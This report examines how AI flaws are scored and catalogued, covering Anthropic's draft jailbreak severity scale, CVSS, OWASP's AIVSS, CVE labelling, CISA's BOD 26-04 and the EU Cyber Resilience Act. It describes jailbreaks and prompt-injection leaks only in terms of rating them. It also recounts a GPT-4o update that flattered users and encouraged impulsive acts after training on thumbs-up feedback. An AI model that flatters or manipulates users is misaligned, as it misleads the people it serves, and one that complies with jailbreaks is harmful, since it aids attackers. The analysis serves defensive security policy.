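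Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
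- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0.

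The capability gain and ease of weaponization axes concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak that takes weeks of skilled prompting but then produces an exploit that would impress a professional scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If a model suggests 50 exploits and only two work, the attacker needs expertise to pick those two.

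If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and anyone can use it. Otherwise, Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

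Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. They may also raise it if the lab cannot quickly block the technique, or if the technique becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

Assessors need this discretion because adding up the scores can understate severity. A well-known trick that slightly helps novices with many kinds of attack could get a higher total than a confidential technique that finds one extremely serious flaw, because the confidential technique scores nothing for breadth and little or nothing for discoverability. An assessor would have to notice this and raise the confidential technique's score.

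If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, since other models could do everything in the report. That result favors Anthropic, which wrote the scale, but the rule is still reasonable because blocking one source of help achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, the lab has to test what else the technique can unlock, not just repeat the examples in the first report. It should also compare the output with what other models provide without a jailbreak, because otherwise a jailbreak that worked on every lab's model might count as no gain for any of them.

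### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run almost any code they wanted on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. NIST gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10, according to Beraud's (2024) article for Red Hat.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain how capability gain changes over time. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021, before the flaw was public, and the model had found it, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something extremely valuable, because no other tool could find the flaw. If somebody jailbroke a model today and got the same output, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

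The CVSS base score is still 10. CVSS has optional ratings for things that change, such as whether a fix is available, but the base score in a CVE record normally stays the same. Both scales can be right because they rate different things. CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j, and an unpatched server is as easy to take over now as it was in 2021. CJS rates the jailbreak, from which an attacker no longer learns anything new.

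The fall to CJS-0 does not break the rule against lowering a level either, because that rule limits an assessor's discretion within one calculation, and this is a new calculation from a different baseline. A CJS level should therefore always have a date, and a lab should recalculate it before using it to decide what to fix.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, likewise expects some advanced cyber capabilities to become commonplace in defensive work. But as the baseline moves, a jailbreak's severity score can fall while the overall danger grows. If several labs released models that freely wrote effective ransomware, a jailbreak that got a more careful lab's model to write it would fall to CJS-0, even though attackers in general would be better off than before. The score would correctly reflect the value of fixing that one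 jailbreak, but the total danger would need to be measured separately.

### OWASP's score for AI systems

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers manipulated models, poisoned data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. It focuses first on OWASP's list of core risks for AI agents. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members come from NIST, CISA, MITRE, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

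AIVSS builds on CVSS. In a 2025 draft, OWASP averaged a flaw's CVSS score with a second score, also out of 10, for features that make an agent riskier, such as autonomy, access to tools and unpredictable behaviour. It then multiplied the result by a factor for the threat context. Later drafts may use a different formula.

Take the GitLab flaw, with its CVSS score of 6.4, and leave the final factor at 1. Suppose the assistant can read issues but does little without being asked, so its agent features score 4:

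(6.4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5.2

Now suppose the same flaw affects an agent that edits code and releases it without approval, and its features score 9:

(6.4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.7

The flaw in the more powerful agent gets a higher score, as it should. But averaging gives odd results at the extremes. The first product's score is lower than under CVSS alone, although the stolen issue is just as private regardless of the product's autonomy. And a flaw that only let someone make the powerful agent write a rude limerick would score 4.5, although its CVSS score is 0.

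Neither CJS nor this version of AIVSS would replace the other. The GitLab flaw gives an attacker a private document but no new hacking skill, so it would probably be CJS-0. A jailbreak of a chat service with no tools could be CJS-4, but its AIVSS score would be close to zero because both of the numbers AIVSS averages would be low.

### Labs grading their own models

One objection to CJS is that labs would rate the severity of their own models' failures. Resilient Cyber compares this to software suppliers maintaining their own scoring systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with private reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many labs before release. Even FAR.AI finds that labs dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

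Suppliers often score their own flaws under CVSS too, as GitLab did, but GitLab published its eight ratings, so anyone can see that the score depends heavily on the integrity rating. Outsiders could scrutinize a CJS level in the same way if labs published the score on each axis and the tests behind it. Capability gain would be fairly easy to check, at least for a jailbreak that is already public, because an outsider could give the same task to other models. The rule against lowering a level is a weaker safeguard, since a lab can still choose low scores to start with.

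Outsiders can also make their own measurements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI in July, compares what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a good measure of effort because two testers can compare amounts of money more easily than opinions about whether a jailbreak is "easy". It is a less useful measure of how much harm the output could do.

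The labs' approach has spread since July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Those criteria closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. A common scale would make labs easier to compare, but the Forum is an association of AI companies, so its involvement doesn't answer the objection about independence. Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to a body with broader membership, such as OWASP, and warns that if every lab and regulator had a separate scale, security teams would have to translate between them.

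0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, uses another scale, which rates jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the rating reflects how many models a tactic affects and how easily someone can redirect it to other subjects. CJS covers ease of redirection under breadth, but none of its four axes counts affected models. A jailbreak that works on eight labs' models could therefore rank much higher with 0DIN than with any of those labs.

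### Deployments, other dangers and sycophancy

CJS also doesn't account for what a deployment lets a model do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's production systems. A lab could reply that it can't know about every deployment, so it should rate the technique and leave deployers to assess their own products. CVSS divides the work similarly, with optional ratings that organisations can adjust to their circumstances. But Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do their own assessments, just as most didn't with CVSS.

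Labs could partly address this by publishing a few versions of each score: one for a model with no tools, one for an agent that reads untrusted text, and one for an agent that can also act without approval. Deployers could then choose the version closest to their own system. This would be less precise than a full assessment, but much more likely to happen.

Another limitation is that CJS covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic also excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cyber classifiers, unless they involve malware or another cyber element. A jailbreak that produced only persuasive letters to defraud pensioners would therefore probably have no CJS level, even if it was public and worked every time.

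The four axes could be extended to subjects other than cyberattacks, but the baseline would be harder to establish. Testers can check in minutes whether an ordinary scanner finds Log4Shell, but they may need a laboratory and permission to do dangerous work to find out whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen is better than a textbook's. They could rely on expert judgement instead, but there would be more disagreement about the scores. Starting with cyberattacks is reasonable, as long as nobody takes a missing score to mean that a jailbreak is harmless.

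The omission of sycophancy is harder to fix. When a chatbot agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the CVSS score is 0 because no system is harmed, and CJS does not apply because nobody has gained an offensive capability. A longer list of dangerous subjects would not help, because sycophancy is not misuse.

CVSS can't rate sycophancy itself, but it can give a substantial score to some attacks that exploit it. Suppose anyone with an ordinary account can easily persuade a review tool to merge a harmful change, and no person checks its decision. With integrity rated "high" and confidentiality and availability rated "none", the score is 6.5. The score would be 0 for a tool that only advises its user, if the user's later mistake doesn't count as an effect of the flaw.

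This is arguably a proper limit on security scoring. A single number that covered both stolen passwords and bad advice would be hard to interpret, and people would disagree about how to weigh one against the other. For sycophancy, it may be better to publish how often the model abandons a correct answer, and on which subjects. Given figures like those for Tarn 1 and Tarn 2, a deployer offering medical information might keep the older model, while one offering help with party invitations might not care.

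## Do the current schemes distort what gets fixed?

Critics of the current schemes worry that gaps in the records change what people fix. For example, a deployer could use published sycophancy rates to choose between two models, but those rates would never appear in a patch queue built from CVE records. The critics are making three claims that need different evidence: that the records misdescribe AI flaws, that labs neglect flaws with no record, and that deployers neglect them too.

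### How the CVE list describes AI flaws

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a system in which one AI agent proposes a category and another criticises the choice. The categories were records unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI, which covers attacks on AI itself. The system classed about 1.57% of the records as relevant to AI, with 1.05% (roughly 1,340) being supply-chain flaws and 0.52% (roughly 670) adversarial AI. This fits the CVE working group's impression that most issues arise in the software around models.

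The study's abstract gives no error rate for these shares, and errors matter a lot for such rare categories. If the agents wrongly put one in 200 of the unrelated records under adversarial AI, those mistakes would account for about 630 of the 670 records in that category. The agents may also have missed records whose descriptions never mention a model. Maugeri recommends that future work draw on full advisories as well as the CVE text, and asks for more detailed write-ups.

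Even a perfect count of records would not show whether attacks on models are rare or rarely recorded. Until recently, there were very few records. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database discussed a vulnerability in a machine learning model, a spam filter that an attacker could copy and then learn to evade. That count apparently missed Apple's Face ID flaw from 2019, so AI flaws can be hard to find even when they are in the database.

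CWE labels should make AI flaws easier to find, but CNAs do not apply them consistently. In early December 2026, 32 records cited CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection. One of them, CVE-2026-124158, covers a different kind of flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business computers. IBM attributes the flaw to an "unqualified library call", in which a program requests a library without specifying its exact location. A logged-in user could exploit this to run code with administrator privileges.

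The description mentions no model or prompt. Judging by the description and the similar numbers, IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for code in places an attacker can control, and someone typed an extra 1. CISA added its own assessment to the record within a day, but the label stayed.

The opposite error is probably more common. For example, a search for CWE-1427 does not find EchoLeak because Microsoft filed it under CWE-74. Automated labelling may not help much yet. At the CVE Program's July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry, and often pick the wrong entry within the right family.

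The records misdescribe some AI flaws, but the effect on repairs is limited. An IBM customer can still read the affected versions and install the fix, regardless of the label. The harm is greater for anyone who uses the labels to allocate next year's budget or to send each record to the right team. A company that forwards everything under CWE-1427 to its AI engineers would send them the IBM flaw but not EchoLeak.

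### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks missed sycophancy in a model update. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it. No test before launch tracked sycophancy,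 even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

OpenAI adds that its launch-blocking safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. Labs may have inherited this focus from security, whose taxonomies share it. But the absence of CVE records for sycophancy can't explain why OpenAI tested for misuse and not for sycophancy, because OpenAI doesn't give CVE identifiers to jailbreaks either.

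Labs work hard on jailbreaks that have no CVE. They build classifiers and pay bounties for jailbreaks, and Anthropic responded quickly to the report that led to export controls on Fable 5. Publicity, regulation and the labs' own fears about misuse seem to drive these priorities.

OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o was also fast. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A CVE record would hardly have sped this up. A shared flaw report on earlier models, with a test that OpenAI could rerun, might have helped before the launch. But OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk and had not made it a reason to stop a release. Afterwards, it committed to treating behaviour problems of this kind as reasons to stop one.

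There is better evidence of neglect among smaller companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI suppliers. Only 64% had any channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies that provide models were the most likely to recognise them, while many that build applications had generic policies that did not address AI security. The policies concentrated on technical flaws, although problems with content dominated the reported incidents. The catalogues need not have caused this mismatch, because a company that has never thought about AI flaws would have the same generic policy under any CVE rules.

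More records could even make labs search less hard for flaws. Several participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, which gives companies a reason not to disclose them. Without settled norms of disclosure, a company may prefer not to know about its flaws and spend too little on finding them. Ordinary software once had the same problem, before such norms gradually emerged.

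### Missing scores and second opinions

Deployers depend on the catalogues more than labs do. A lab can test its own model and read its users' complaints, but a company with thousands of programs relies on scanners, which miss any flaw without a CVE record. Flaws that usually lack one include jailbreakability, sycophancy and, under OpenAI's policy, ordinary flaws on OpenAI's own servers.

A record may also lack the details a deployer needs, because NIST now adds them promptly only to priority records. These include records of flaws in critical software and of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. NIST labels the rest "Lowest Priority". It has also moved its unprocessed backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, and it now re-examines a modified record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. Anyone can email NIST to ask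 it to add details to a particular record, but they have to know that the record matters.

A flaw outside the priorities gets no routine score from NIST, so if its CNA gave none either, a deployer may have no score at all. This was already fairly common before the change. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed what was known about each record 30 days after its publication. Of 38,368 records from mid-March to December 2025, about 18% had no usable score under CVSS 3.0 or 3.1. The share was 8% for 15,141 records from the first quarter of 2026. (Some of these may have had a score under CVSS 4.0, which the study did not use.)

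Most of the scores in that study came from someone other than NIST, so for most flaws NIST's withdrawal removes a second opinion rather than the only score. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) warns that suppliers' data vary in quality and depth, so security teams may have to check more of it themselves. For AI flaws, a second opinion would be useful in judging, for example, whether GitLab's prompt injection deserved a high integrity rating.

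A second score can also mislead. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe CVE-2025-68613, which a provider other than NIST had scored at 9.9 a week after publication. By day 30, NIST's database had its own score of 8.8, which pushed the flaw out of the top 5% by severity. Less than two months later, CISA listed it as exploited.

### How poorly CVSS predicts exploitation

Many security teams use the CVSS base score to decide what to patch first, although it does not estimate whether anyone will attempt an attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested how well this works for a team that can examine only 5% of new records. They ranked the records by CVSS, and separately by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. They then checked which flaws CISA added to its list of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

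| Records published | Records selected | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Picking records at random would have caught about two of the 40, so CVSS did only slightly better than chance in 2025. One reason is that so many flaws have the same high score. That year, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to records tied at 9.8, which the researchers selected in order of publication. Other choices among the tied records would have caught between three and nine exploited flaws, still well short of EPSS. The early 2026 numbers are too small to tell which system was better, since different choices among the ties could have given CVSS anything from one to five.

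Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement between them. In a separate analysis of exploited flaws, fewer than 20% ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before CISA listed them. CVSS tended to give high scores to flaws that attackers later exploited.

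The two studies can both be right. A system can give high scores to most exploited flaws and still be a poor guide if it gives equally high scores to thousands of flaws that nobody exploits. EPSS can also be useful for ranking flaws even when the probabilities it assigns are low. Neither study looked specifically at AI flaws, so it remains unknown whether EPSS, which is trained on past exploitation, works for attacks on AI, which have so little history.

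This weakens one part of the complaint about distortion. When a jailbreak scores 0 under CVSS, the score is a poor guide to its danger, but the same is true of the scores for many ordinary flaws. A deployer that relies on CVSS alone will set poor priorities whether or not its software contains a model.

### Deadlines under BOD 26-04

US federal agencies have been moving away from severity scores for several years. A 2019 CISA directive required them to fix critical and high-severity flaws on systems exposed to the internet, as Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching* recounts. A 2021 directive created the list of exploited vulnerabilities and set deadlines for fixing them. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced both with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest.

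In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), four questions determine the deadline:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw on CISA's exploited list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

Agencies must start working to these deadlines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the federal government. FedRAMP will make its corresponding rules for cloud providers compulsory on the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

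The chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, for example, discloses its hidden instructions. In the CVE record, CISA lists public attack code but no known attacks, and judges that an attacker could not automate the attack and would gain only partial control. Under the directive, an agency could therefore probably defer the repair, which seems right for a leak that mainly helps someone prepare another attack. The directive handles this case better than a rule based on the "medium" severity rating would.

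But the directive leaves agencies just as dependent on CVE identifiers. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency has to answer only the one about exposure. For a flaw with no identifier, such as a jailbreak its staff heard about at a conference, the agency would have to judge automation and impact itself, which a busy team is unlikely to do.

Some evidence suggests that deployers respond to official lists. WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, cites research in which organisations patched flaws on CISA's exploited list 3.5 times faster than other flaws. However, CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and organisations would probably hurry to fix many of those anyway, so listing may have had a large effect or almost none.

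### A legal duty to report vulnerabilities

In Europe, calling something a vulnerability can now create a legal duty. The European Union's *CRA regulation* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software products, including remote processing that a product needs to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. The duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

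The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition combines weaknesses and vulnerabilities, which CWE and CVE keep separate, and it applies whether or not anybody has assigned an identifier. Jailbreakability is plainly a susceptibility, but the duty to report applies only to an *actively exploited* vulnerability, meaning that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor using it against a system whose owner had not given permission.

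If a criminal used an attack like EchoLeak to read a company's mail, the supplier would almost certainly have to report it. It is less clear whether a lab would have to report that a user jailbroke its chatbot to write malware. The lab owns the system and has forbidden this use, so the user arguably lacked permission, but the user was allowed to send prompts and may not have interfered with anything else. The duty to report does not cover sycophancy when no attacker is involved, however many people it misleads. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot that exists only as a website is a product under the Act. An app that depends on a hosted model fits the definition more easily.

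Most of the Act's other obligations apply from December 2027, including one that could matter a great deal for model-level flaws. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and also deal with it in the product. If a model counts as a component, a deployer that sells software containing a model could no longer work around a flaw in it without telling the lab.

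The Act may therefore correct some neglect by labs and deployers, but it won't fill the gaps in the public record. Manufacturers send their reports to national incident-response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and other deployers may never see them. The Act could also create a new distortion, since a supplier that wants to avoid the 24-hour reporting deadline has a reason to call a jailbreak a content problem.

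### Would more records bury the urgent ones?

Adding model flaws to the catalogues could make matters worse for deployers, who already receive far more records than they can examine. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another count the next morning found 97,664, still twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

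Google counts exploited flaws more narrowly. It found 141 between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Monthly disclosures more than doubled over those eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740.

At the CVE Program's July forum, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many complained of duplicates, false positives and polished AI-written reports of flaws with no security impact. They spent much of their time deciding which reports described real vulnerabilities and whether those qualified for a CVE, and several mentioned burnout. Jailbreak reports would require more of these decisions.

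The number of records is a weaker objection. If adversarial AI still made up 0.52% of the list, it would account for about 520 of this year's first 100,000 records. Ten times as many would be 5,200, a noticeable addition but only half of what the list gained in August. However, a few organisations can change the totals quickly. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that publications from January to April were 46% above forecast, almost entirely because two organisations had greatly increased their output. A CNA that gave every rewording of a jailbreak its own identifier for every model could do the same.

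AI-related flaws are not obviously less urgent than others. The security company Expel reviewed more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI suppliers and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. VulnCheck's figure for all CVEs is lower, at 1.4%, but the two are not directly comparable because Expel's includes risk factors as well as observed attacks.

At the forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't show whether an organisation should fix it first. Deployers who sort records by exploitation and exposure could handle some additional records about models with little extra work. Those who work through records in order of severity score would have more trouble, but they already miss most of the flaws that attackers later exploit.

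### What would show a causal effect

This evidence is compatible with the catalogues having either a large or a small effect on repairs. To find out which, researchers would have to compare flaws that differ only in whether they have a record. Simply comparing flaws with and without CVEs would mislead, because CNAs tend to give identifiers to the more serious ones.

For deployers, delays between a flaw's announcement and its CVE record could provide a fairer test. Metabase announced its flaw four days before the CVE record appeared, so a researcher could check whether customers began upgrading faster once it did. CISA added the flaw to its exploited list a day later, which would mix two effects, but a study of many AI products with different delays could separate them. A researcher could also compare how quickly organisations patched low-priority flaws before and after NIST's change in April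 2026. Flaws on the exploited list, which NIST has always prioritised, could serve as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same months. This would measure the effect of the details NIST adds, not of the identifier itself.

Labs would be harder to study. If one lab began assigning CVEs to jailbreaks and a similar lab did not, a researcher could compare how their repair times changed. But faster repairs would not prove that the old arrangement had distorted what gets fixed, because the lab might have taken staff away from a more harmful problem, such as sycophancy. The researcher would need to track both kinds of flaw and estimate the harm from each.

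Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for flaws in models, but a related study indicates that the method is feasible. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its models, by comparing vulnerabilities at participating firms with those at other firms. Among other things, it measures whether attackers exploited a flaw within 60 or 90 days of publication, excluding flaws that had not been public that long. A study of classification could use the same design to compare flaws that received a CVE with flaws that did not. For labs, it would also need the dates when they received each report and fixed the flaw, which outsiders can rarely see.
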